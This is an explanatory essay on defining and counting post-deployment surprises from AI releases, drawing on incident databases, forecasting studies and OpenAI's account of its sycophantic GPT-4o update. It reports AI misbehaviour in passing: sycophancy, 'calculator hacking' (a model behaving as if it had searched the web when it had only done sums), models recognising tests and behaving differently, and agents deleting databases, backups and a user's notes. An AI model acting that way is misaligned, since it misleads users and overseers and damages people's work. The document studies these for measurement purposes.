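# Operational definitions of a post-deployment surprise for AI model releases

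## What a count of surprises needs before it can start

A post-deployment surprise, in the loosest sense, is something unexpected that an AI model does after release. Developers now test their models at length before releasing them. If the tests have improved, users, journalists and the developers themselves should be running into fewer unexpected behaviours afterwards. Checking whether they are requires counting the surprises for each release, which first requires deciding what counts as a surprise.

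A *release* is a model, or a dated update to a model, that a developer makes available to users outside the team that built it. *Deployment* is the period after release, when the model answers users' requests. Before release, developers run *pre-deployment evaluations*. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, describes model evaluations as tests for particular capabilities, such as giving useful instructions for building weapons, and particular tendencies, such as showing gender bias when rating job applications. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Around the day of release, the developer usually publishes a *system card*, a document that reports the test results.

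No one expects this work to catch everything. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, advised them to expect to discover some problems only after deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives the example of a user who found, years after OpenAI's GPT-3 first went into use, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in an undocumented way. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) still says that model providers typically encounter the full range of failures at deployment, because only then do enough different people use the model in enough different ways.

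Testing has since changed, though. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report a method that OpenAI used on its GPT-5 series. They take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, have the unreleased model write a new one, and count the misbehaviour in the new replies. In categories where both methods applied and the rate of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, these simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an older set of deliberately difficult prompts.

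That is a gain in forecasting, but it doesn't show whether releases surprise people less. Good results on conventional tests wouldn't show this either, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional evaluations, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model with better results may just have become better at recognising tests, so the surprises themselves need to be counted.

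The count needs an *operational definition*, meaning a rule that two people could apply to the same record and get the same answer. "Count the behaviours that came as a shock" does not meet this standard, because two readers of the same news story will disagree about what was shocking. "Count the newspaper articles from the thirty days after release that contain the model's name and the word 'unexpected'" does meet it, but the total would not be worth knowing. Agreement between counters is therefore not enough to make a count useful. It is still necessary, because without it a fall in the number from one year to the next may only mean that a different person did the counting.

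### Failure, incident, surprise, scandal

People who talk about a release going wrong tend to confuse failures, incidents, surprises and scandals. A failure means the model did something wrong, an incident means harm followed, a surprise means someone did not expect what happened, and a scandal means many people heard about it. One event can easily be all four, so it helps to look at invented cases that are only one.

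A single failure might involve a user asking a model which weekday a date in 1931 fell on and getting the wrong answer. The system card lists calendar arithmetic as a weakness, the user notices the mistake, and no one else hears of it.

An incident can occur without a failure. Suppose a swindler has a model translate a letter that begs an elderly man for money. The translation has no errors, and the man pays. Before release, the developer had written that the model would translate letters without judging their contents, and had accepted that some would be fraudulent. The police open a file, but no newspaper reports the case.

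Suppose an evaluator bets a colleague that a model trained almost entirely on English text can't write correct Welsh verse, then finds that it can. This is a surprise, but nothing has gone wrong, and only the evaluator and her colleague know about it.

A model release can cause a scandal without causing a surprise. Suppose a developer announces a month ahead that its next model will not recommend candidates in elections. Columnists attack the policy, then attack it again before several million readers when the model is released and behaves as announced. The criticism is widely read, but nobody had reason to expect the model to behave differently.

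Translating the swindler's letter could fairly be called a failure, since a better model would have refused, so "failure" needs a standard. One option is the developer's own standard. Some developers publish documents that describe how a model is meant to behave, which Chan calls model specs in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The model did its job according to a spec that permits translating any letter, but it failed by the victim's standard. Either standard can be used in a counting rule, as long as it is specified there.

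"Incident" is also hard to define. Databases disagree on whether it includes near misses, and a definition can also depend on publicity. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition used by AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, which describes an incident partly as an event that "becomes public". Under that wording, an injury that never became public would not be an incident.

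The technical literature also distinguishes surprise from harm. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) proposes a monitor for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. The monitor sets a yes-or-no surprise flag when an observation differs by more than a fixed margin from every outcome the designers anticipated. The flag alone does not stop the agent. If surprise is high and a separate signal called regret is low, the monitor classifies the event as a benign anomaly and continues monitoring.

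*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for tracking the risk of a deployed system, likewise uses "surprise" for the gap between predicted and observed behaviour. It defines risk separately as expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. A harm that the developer had forecast therefore counts as much as an equally likely and equally bad one that the developer had never considered.

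### Surprising to whom, relative to what, and when

Neuroscientists have studied surprise longer than AI researchers have, and they haven't settled on a definition either. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions and begins with the example of a person who opens the curtains on a snow-covered street after a forecast of sun. In the models it covers, surprise depends on how an observation relates to what the person expected, so a neighbour who had read a forecast of snow would feel little surprise at the same street.

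The question "Was that behaviour surprising?" is incomplete unless it specifies an observer, something that observer believed earlier, and a date.

The observer might be the developer, an outside evaluator, a user or the general public, and each starts with different knowledge of the model. OpenAI notes on its alignment research blog that outside evaluators generally cannot see the private conversations that give the best evidence of how models behave in use. A developer can have a behaviour recorded in a spreadsheet for weeks before anyone else learns of it.

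Chan proposes a procedure that records the expectations of a specific actor, such as a company's evaluation team. The team receives the results of one set of tests, then predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task in another set, which the team may read about but not run. A judge compares the predictions with what the model does. A score near 50% is evidence that the team understands little about how its test results generalize to new situations. The score applies only to that team with that information, and another team could get a different score for the same model.

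Whether a result counts as a surprise depends just as much on the earlier belief. In GPT-5.1, OpenAI's researchers found a habit they call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. By the time of GPT-5.4 they knew the habit well and had forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues report that the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone who believed the forecast had a very good reason to be surprised, but someone who believed only that the habit existed had none. Williams and colleagues grade their own predictions by asking separately whether their list missed an important type of misbehaviour, whether known types became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates came.

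Their study also shows that the cutoff date for expectations can be ambiguous. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. A rule that compares events with "what the developer expected beforehand" has to specify which set to use.

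Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, put much of this into a formula. Let A be something that the system produces, and let H be the record of failures observed so far. An unseen failure is an output for which

fail(A) · unseen(A, H) = 1.

Each function returns 0 or 1. The first returns 1 if A contains a failure, and the second returns 1 if A contains a failure mode that is absent from H. Their product is 1 only if both are. The same output can score 1 against a short record and 0 against a longer one, but the definition requires that adding failures to H never make a familiar failure new. A developer with a fuller record will therefore encounter fewer unseen failures, even if the model has not changed.

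Li and colleagues leave the exact meaning of "unseen" open and offer several versions, which can classify the same event differently. Suppose an agent deleted a database during testing and deletes a set of backups after release. If "unseen" means missing from the developer's fixed list of failure types, and the list includes destructive deletion, the second event is not unseen. If it means that existing fixes would not have prevented the event, and the fix protected only databases, the second event is unseen. If it means "not similar enough to anything in the record", the answer depends on how much similarity the developer requires. An unseen failure may also have been expected. H holds what testers have observed, so a failure that they predicted but never managed to produce still counts as unseen when a user runs into it.

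### Writing the count down

"Post-deployment surprise" seems to have no standard definition, so the phrase has a definite meaning only when a counting rule comes with it. Williams and colleagues describe developers as "surprised" by failures after release but do not define the word. Related terms are unsettled too. The US standards institute NIST (2026) calls common terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems "nascent", and Sidhu and colleagues find that repositories and laws define even "incident" differently, though that word is used far more in official contexts.

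The count N(r, D) is the number of events after release r that satisfy the counting rule D, which has four parts. The *scope* is the set of products, users and kinds of behaviour under examination. The *criterion* is the test an event must pass. The *unit* is what counts as one event, which determines whether a thousand users with the same complaint add one or a thousand to the total. The *observation window* is the period after release during which events count.

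One published prediction comes close to having all four parts. Before they looked at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above a certain frequency. They were testing a forecasting method and did not present the prediction as a definition of surprise, but it can be read as the following counting rule.

| Part of D | The prediction for GPT-5.4 |
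|---|---|
| Scope | Misaligned behaviour in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, without business accounts, coding agents or chats with file attachments |
| Criterion | The behaviour fits none of the categories fixed in advance |
| Unit | A type of behaviour that turns up at least 10 times in about 700,000 sampled items |
| Observation window | Day 7 to day 21 after release |

The audit found no new type, so N(GPT-5.4, D) = 0. A new type would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times if its frequency were about 0.00286% (one item in 35,000) or higher. A type at that frequency would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such types, the chance of missing any of them stays below 5%, assuming that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations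 would almost certainly leave the count at zero, however serious it was.

The zero also depends on other parts of the rule. The rule would not have counted a new misbehaviour that OpenAI found and fixed by the fifth day, before the window opened, or one confined to coding agents, which were outside the scope. N is also a raw total that is not adjusted for how heavily people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model can give safe answers throughout a small trial and dangerous ones once it handles billions of requests.

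Of the four parts, the criterion defines what makes an event a surprise, and there are four main candidates. An event meets an acknowledgement criterion if the developer has stated publicly that the behaviour occurred. It meets a corrective-action criterion if the developer rolled back, patched, restricted or withdrew the release because of the behaviour. It meets a severity criterion if the harm reached a set amount or was of a set kind. It meets a novelty criterion if the behaviour was neither known nor forecast before the release.

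## How incident databases decide what to record

Several organisations keep public lists of cases in which AI systems caused trouble. They mostly choose entries by asking whether an AI system helped to cause harm, so a list can include events that everyone expected and leave out harmless ones that surprised the developer. The number of entries is therefore not a reliable measure of whether releases have become less surprising.

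### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. People submit reports, such as news articles or court filings, and editors decide whether each one describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) contains the current rules, dated 1 October 2026. It defines an *AI incident* as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated", such as a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. An *AI issue* is an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". For example, if a researcher publishes a way to make the car's software misread a stop sign, that is an issue until the method plays a part in a real collision or near miss.

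The definitions include the word "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without investigating it. A record therefore does not establish that the developer broke a law, or even that the system had a defect.

At first the database had no category for issues. Two years after its launch, it held more than 300 incidents based on more than 2,000 reports, and the editors had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of at least nine reports about facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. The editors were holding these reports until someone documented the software misidentifying a person. McGregor and his co-authors proposed the issue category for such reports. They took the idea from computer security,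 where a public catalogue treats a known weakness in a web server's code separately from an event in which a server exposes private data. They also introduced the *variant*, a repeat of a known incident, so that editors would not have to write a full record for every misidentification at the same checkpoint.

### The five-question test

An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) answers five questions to decide whether a report describes an incident. In a hypothetical example, a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft a motion, the chatbot invents a precedent, and the lawyer files the motion without checking it. The judge can't find the precedent and orders a correction.

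The editor of an incident database first checks whether a report describes a specific event, such as a lawyer filing a document with chatbot-invented precedents on a particular day. An article about chatbots' general tendency to invent precedents would not be enough.

Next, the incident must involve an identifiable AI system. The editor needs a source establishing that the lawyer used a chatbot, but she doesn't have to know which one.

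The system must also have helped to cause the harm. Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The chatbot need not be the only cause or even the main one, and here the lawyer's carelessness also contributed. This test excludes cases in which AI is only part of the background. If a company collects employee data to train a model and then leaks the data through an ordinary password mistake, the AIID does not count the leak as an AI incident.

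The editor then looks for harm, or credible near harm, to someone or something she can identify. Atherton and McGregor list minor harms that may qualify, including a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension and short-lived damage to someone's reputation. A user's annoyance alone does not qualify.

Finally, she asks whether the evidence is adequate. At least one source must support the essential facts, and she must be able to describe the remaining doubts without making the record speculative.

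The filed motion passes. All five answers would be the same if the chatbot's developer had written in the system card that the model often invents precedents, and had published an accurate estimate of how often. They would also be the same if the developer had tested the model on legal questions for months and never seen it invent one.

Expectations do come up elsewhere in the AIID's documents. Atherton and McGregor give editors three ways to view an event (as misuse, a failure or a security problem), and they describe a failure as harmful behaviour contrary to the intended task or to "reasonable expectations". But an event can enter the database without being a failure, since misuse also qualifies. The AI Incident Database's *Why "AI Incidents"?* also invites readers to discover how recently deployed systems have "produced unexpected outcomes in the real world". That is a reason for keeping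 the database, but editors do not test individual reports against it.

### Near harm and the robot that stops itself

A near harm requires a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not stopped it. Atherton and McGregor illustrate this with two robots. One behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is a near harm. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, which usually is not a near harm because a built-in safeguard worked. They also count a voice-cloning scam as a near harm if the caller has persuaded someone to transfer money, a bank employee steps in before the transfer, and a source documents both the scam and the intervention.

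This distinction is sensible for a database of harm but awkward for counting surprises, because the two robots may have moved in the same way. If nobody had expected an arm to swing towards the workbench, the swing was just as surprising when the robot stopped itself.

Suppose a new chatbot model starts adding dangerous instructions to its gardening answers, and the developer's automatic filter blocks every dangerous answer. The developer has learned something alarming about its model, but the AIID would usually have nothing to record. If the developer then replaced the filter with employees who intercepted those answers by hand, some of the same outputs might become near harms, even though the model had not changed.

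### What the AIID leaves out

Atherton and McGregor also list kinds of report that editors should normally reject, including benchmark failures and errors or invented facts that stay within testing or private drafting. If the lawyer had caught the false precedent before filing, the AIID would normally treat it as a product error or an issue. It would normally treat a chatbot's wrong answer the same way if nobody relied on it.

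Outages normally don't count as incidents, even when thousands of users find a chatbot unavailable on the same morning. An editor needs a documented consequence, such as an interruption to emergency care, before she can create an incident. A security researcher's demonstration that an attack would work is normally recorded as an issue, not an incident, if it has no real target. An attempted attack on a real target can qualify as an incident even if it fails, as long as the harm was credible and something independent of the system prevented it.

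These exclusions are presumptions, so a source in any of the groups can still qualify if it documents an event that meets the tests for cause and harm. But they exclude much of what a study of surprises would cover. GPT-3's "solidgoldmagikarp" malfunction would count as an issue at most, unless it had consequences for someone. Calculator hacking was far more common in GPT-5.4 than OpenAI's researchers had forecast, but a wrong forecast is not a harm, so an editor would still need to find someone the behaviour had affected.

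### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member states, separates actual from potential harm more strictly. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

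- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. A near miss, such as the bank employee stopping the transfer, is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the AIID can record it as an incident. The OECD's hazards also include much of what the AIID calls issues, because Perset and Aranda count risks that could lead to an incident. As a result, two people counting "AI incidents" can get different totals from the same events without either making a mistake.

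The OECD's definitions don't require surprise either. They count deliberate misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose as "use", so a system can work correctly and still be involved in an incident. Some incidents may even occur before release. Perset and Aranda point out that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright before the model is broadly deployed.

The OECD spent more than 18 months on these definitions and deliberately left them flexible. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that each jurisdiction can decide which incidents and hazards it wants to address. This flexibility helps governments agree on a text, but two countries could accept the whole text and still count different events.

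### How the OECD's monitor applies the definitions

The OECD uses the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) to apply its definitions to the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how AIM works.

The raw material comes from Event Registry, a company that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. The AIM retrieves the events that carry tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", roughly 1,000 a day. Each then goes through the following steps:

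1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of the event and discards it if it seems unrelated to incidents and hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies what remains as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
2. The models repeat this process on the individual articles, this time using their content. If the articles point to a different label from the summary, the event takes the label that is most common among its articles.
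3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details, such as the type of harm, its severity and the people affected. It works from three articles, each from a different and highly ranked news outlet.
4. The system looks up the ten existing summaries that are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the AIM creates a new entry.

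The vote in the second step can overturn the original label. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident has three articles, and it becomes a hazard because the model labels two of them as hazards. If the model finds neither an incident nor a hazard in any of the articles, the AIM drops the event as unrelated. The label therefore depends partly on how journalists cover an event, since two articles about what might have gone wrong can outweigh one that reports an injury.

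The OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a lawsuit filed months after a crash may get its own entry, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the existing record. It is unclear how many entries this produces, because the overview gives about 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.

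The OECD's AIM can include cases on loose grounds. One incident, from November 2026, involved someone who exploited a flaw in third-party software and obtained data about Korean corporate accounts for Claude, Anthropic's AI service. According to the machine-written explanation, the case qualifies because the accounts belonged to an AI service. Going by the summary, the AIID would probably reject it, since no AI component caused the leak. The AIM also lists a Turkish plan for AI-managed drone corridors as a hazard, although no incidents have occurred according to the entry. In another entry, Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes while editing his files. The AIM classifies this as an incident even though he later recovered them, and an AIID editor would have to decide whether the temporary loss was more than an inconvenience.

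Some AIM entries contradict themselves. According to the summary of a police warning in Hyderabad, hackers are using AI agents and causing "significant financial fraud", but the explanation underneath classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm has occurred yet. The explanations also refer to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", two categories missing from the published three-way classification. Anyone trying to reproduce the AIM's count from its published method would have to guess how the models use them.

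The OECD itself calls the AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". It may still work well enough for following what the press reports about AI harms, but researchers can't assume that each entry is a checked fact about a model.

### The change of method in November 2024

The AIM has worked this way only since November 2024. Before that, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a smaller model that Event Registry had trained for the task judged whether individual sentences described an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. In validation, about 89% of the cases it flagged were incidents, and it found about 90% of the actual incidents. It was much worse at identifying the type of harm, scoring 57% on a measure that combines those two kinds of accuracy. The OECD's overview of the current method gives no such figures, so outsiders can't tell from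 it whether the new system makes more or fewer mistakes than the old one.

The old method also defined an incident or hazard differently, as an "unexpected or unintended event" that resulted in harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance". This is the closest that any of these databases has come to defining a surprise. A harmless oddity could have qualified just because the system had not performed as expected.

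Even so, the old wording would not have produced a reliable count of surprises. An event only had to be unexpected *or* unintended, so a harm that the developer accurately forecast but did not want could still qualify. The definition also didn't specify whose expectations mattered. The model learned from labelled examples, so the word "unexpected" could affect its output only to the extent that the labels reflected it.

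The OECD says it is still re-annotating its older records with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 may combine two different measurements, and a jump at that point may have nothing to do with AI systems. Some of the difference may remain even after that if the OECD re-annotates only the entries it had already collected, because this would remove some of the old model's false alarms but wouldn't recover the events that the model missed.

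### AIAAIC and the wider category of controversies

AIAAIC, the repository whose definition of an incident depends partly on publicity, collects a wider range of cases, which it describes as "incidents and controversies" connected with AI, algorithms and automation. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the project began privately in June 2019 as an attempt to understand the reputational risks of AI. AIAAIC still reflects that origin in its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where it expresses particular interest in cases that caused demonstrable harm, but also in cases where a system's real or perceived lack of transparency contributed to a backlash.

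This includes some harmless surprises that the AIID would reject, if people argued about them in public. It also includes arguments about behaviour the developer had announced in advance. The formal definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote covers any "known or unknown event" that meets its other conditions, so prior knowledge seems irrelevant.

### Why an incident count is not a surprise count

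The table below compares incidents with surprises, using invented examples. Here, an incident is an event that passes the AIID's test, and a surprise is a behaviour that the developer had neither documented nor forecast before release.

| | Incident | Not an incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | An agent deletes a shop's only copy of its accounts, in a way that no test had produced | A chatbot answers questions about chess in rhyme, which does no harm and which the tests missed |
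| **Not a surprise** | A swindler impersonates a finance director with a video tool that works exactly as designed | A model writes essays that are longer than the user asked for, as its system card warned |

Atherton and McGregor use a deepfake scam as their example of misuse, and they note that it can count as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) even if the tool "functioned as designed". The developer may have listed fraud as a likely misuse months before release. If so, it would have learned nothing new about this case from further testing for unknown behaviour, although better protection against misuse might have prevented the scam.

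Let *a* be the number of surprising incidents, *b* the number of incidents that surprised nobody at the developer, and *c* the number of surprises that were not incidents. The database total is *a* + *b*, while the number of surprises is *a* + *c*. Better testing should reduce *a* and *c* but may do little about *b*, which can grow because more scammers have learned to use the tools, so incidents can rise while surprises fall. The reverse can happen if developers get better at preventing familiar kinds of fraud but release models with a growing number of strange, harmless habits.

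A counting rule could reasonably leave out harmless behaviour and count only harms the developer had not foreseen. But the databases don't separate these from harms the developer had foreseen. An AIID record has fields for the date, the developer, the people harmed and the system involved, among other things, but none for whether the developer had foreseen the behaviour. The AIM's entries give the industry, the type of harm and often the system's degree of autonomy, but not the developer's expectations. Anyone who wants to count only unforeseen harms has to check each incident against what the developer had published before release.

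Database totals may still follow surprises quite well if journalists mostly write about AI systems that do something unexpected, because *a* may then dominate the databases. Journalists probably do favor such events to some extent. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID is likely to over-represent spectacular events, along with prominent companies, wealthy countries and reporting in English. But a total that follows surprises only because editors and reporters like them will also change when their interests change. For example, newspapers may stop covering invented precedents once they are no longer a novelty, and the count could fall even while lawyers continue to file them.

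### Using the databases anyway

The databases are still the best place to start looking for surprising incidents. Each AIID record contains a dated event, the reports about it and the name of the system, if the sources identify it. Editors must preserve the reports' wording, so researchers who disagree about an event can work from the same evidence. Editors also add later responses to an event, such as a suspended feature or an updated model, to its record.

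Atherton and McGregor ask editors not to treat a later recall or court verdict as proof that the risk was obvious when the event happened, and to keep track of what people knew at each stage. Anyone judging whether an event was new to its developer needs to do the same, because after a scandal it is easy to find a sentence in an old system card that seems to have predicted it.

The boundary rules may be even more useful than the records, because the editors developed them by arguing over real submissions. Someone designing a count of surprises could keep the questions about a specific event, an identifiable system and adequate evidence, and replace the question about harm with one about what the developer expected. The chatbot that rhymes about chess would then qualify if someone had documented it, and so would the robot that shut itself down if nobody had foreseen the movement. The designer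 would have to reconsider benchmark failures and private drafts, which the AIID mostly excludes for lack of harm.

Matching incident records to model releases takes extra work because a product can change a great deal while keeping its name. A record that names ChatGPT, for example, may not specify which model was answering. The incident totals also come without usage figures for each system, and Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting them as comparative safety rates unless the researcher can supply those figures and account for the gaps in coverage. The number of incidents listed under a company's name can also change without a new event, because editors sometimes merge two entries for the same company.

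These records do not contain harmless surprises that never caused a public controversy. Users' posts and outside evaluators' reports will include some of them. Only the developer will know about the others, which can be counted only if the developer discloses them.

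## Counting what the developer acknowledges

One option is to count the developer's own disclosures, so that an event counts as a surprise if the developer publicly confirms it. Developers confirm things in different ways, however, and the wording determines whether a statement reveals anything about testing. Acknowledgements come in three strengths:

- A *confirmation* states that the behaviour happened.
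- A *disavowal* adds that the developer did not intend it.
- An *admission* adds that testing before release missed it.

Suppose users complain that a new chatbot refuses to discuss doses of common medicines. If the developer replies that this is its new policy, it has confirmed the behaviour, but the model is working as planned. If it calls the refusals a mistake, it has disavowed them, but testers may have reported the mistake weeks earlier and managers may have decided to release the model anyway. The event is evidence of a gap in testing only if the developer also says that its tests had not revealed the refusals.

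Every stronger acknowledgment also counts as the weaker kinds, so there are always at least as many confirmations as admissions. Admissions are the most directly relevant to whether better testing has made releases less surprising.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made an unusually detailed admission after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

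OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it tried to reduce the problem quickly by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation). On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation was a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company confirmed that the update had been too flattering, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback, and wrote that it "fell short". It promised to expand its evaluations but did not say that the existing ones had missed the problem.

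OpenAI made that statement a few days later, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025): "We didn't catch this before launch". The post also gave a probable cause. During one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. Among other changes, the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

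The update had done well in most of the checks before release. *Offline evaluations*, which use prepared sets of prompts to test areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend long periods talking to each new model, had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

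None of the checks required for release specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users.

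Another weakness of the A/B test was that it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could therefore do well on the test, because a thumbs-up for flattery looks the same as one for a correct answer.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers had doubts. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It then announced several changes:

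- It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- It committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly.
- It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.
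- It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

### Was it a surprise if testers had noticed something?

The answer depends on the strength of acknowledgement that the rule requires.

If the rule requires the developer to confirm the behaviour, the update counts, because OpenAI did so in its first post. The testers' impressions don't affect whether the behaviour occurred.

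The update also counts if the rule requires a disavowal. OpenAI did not want a sycophantic model, and would not have wanted one even if every tester had predicted the behaviour. A developer can expect behaviour it doesn't intend, so a disavowal is weak evidence of what the developer expected.

Admissions are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that it had not caught the problem, so the update counts as a surprise on that wording alone. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Doubts about tone are not enough for a developer to predict that the model will encourage an angry user to act on impulse. The admission therefore seems accurate, although the testers had noticed a sign of the problem.

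In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the "biggest miss" appeared to be letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. On this view, both the testing and the decision to release were failures. A new sycophancy evaluation would improve the testing, but managers could still ignore the next vague warning. A count of admissions therefore needs to record what went wrong in each case. Here, OpenAI had no specific test for the behaviour, its A/B test results were misleadingly positive, and it overruled a vague warning.

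The event also gained strength within a few days:

| Strength required | After the first post | After the post of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Counts | Counts |
| Disavowal | Counts | Counts |
| Admission | Does not count | Counts |

A researcher who counted admissions after the first post but before the second would have recorded zero for this update. Willison had criticised the first post as "relatively thin", and OpenAI might never have published another. A counting rule therefore needs a deadline for acknowledgements as well as an observation window for events. It should also require an explicit statement that testing missed the behaviour. Otherwise readers might disagree about whether the first post's promise of better evaluations counts as an admission.

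### The case for relying on the developer

The developer has the best records of what it expected before a release. Outsiders could see that OpenAI's April update flattered people, but they learned only from the company's account that the offline evaluations had looked good, that some testers had been uneasy, and that no release check measured sycophancy. Without that account, they would have had to guess whether OpenAI had missed the behaviour or knowingly accepted it.

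Acknowledgements are also easy to verify. A public statement has a date and an author, and two people who read it will usually agree on how strong an admission it is. Developers rarely have a reason to invent failures, because an admission can drive away customers or help someone who is suing them.

That argument is weaker when the developer knew about a fault and released the model anyway. "Our tests missed it" is then a more comfortable explanation than "we knew and took the risk", so some admissions may overstate how surprised the developer was. OpenAI's account is more credible on this point because the company also described the warning it had overruled.

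The main objection is that the developer decides what to disclose. A developer may report nothing because nothing surprising happened, because it has not noticed a surprise, or because it prefers not to say. The rule counts zero surprises in all three cases, so a company that investigates its failures and publishes the results will look less predictable than one that keeps quiet.

### How often developers respond

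Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) have tagged responses to incidents since the beginning of 2023. They define a response as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined a March 2025 copy of the database, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Of the incidents added since tagging began, 5.8% had a response.

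Even this figure includes many statements that are not acknowledgements. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues judged only five to be official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest recorded how victims, legislators and others had reacted, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. These replies often shifted the blame. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, its publisher's spokesperson did not confirm the accusation, but said that an outside supplier had assured the company that humans had written the articles.

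The official statements revealed little about testing either. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages within 24 hours of its release, and a Google statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues found that the organisations said they intended to learn from these events but did not explain what they had learned. An organisation can disavow a behaviour in this way without explaining why its tests had not prevented it.

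The 5.8% is a poor estimate of how often AI developers acknowledge surprises. The AIID includes many incidents unrelated to the release of a new model, such as Tesla crashes and deepfake scams. Its editors also rely mainly on media reports, so the database may not record a response even when a developer has published a full explanation on its own website. The figure does show that researchers can't expect to find an acknowledgement for most incidents in the database, whatever the developers knew.

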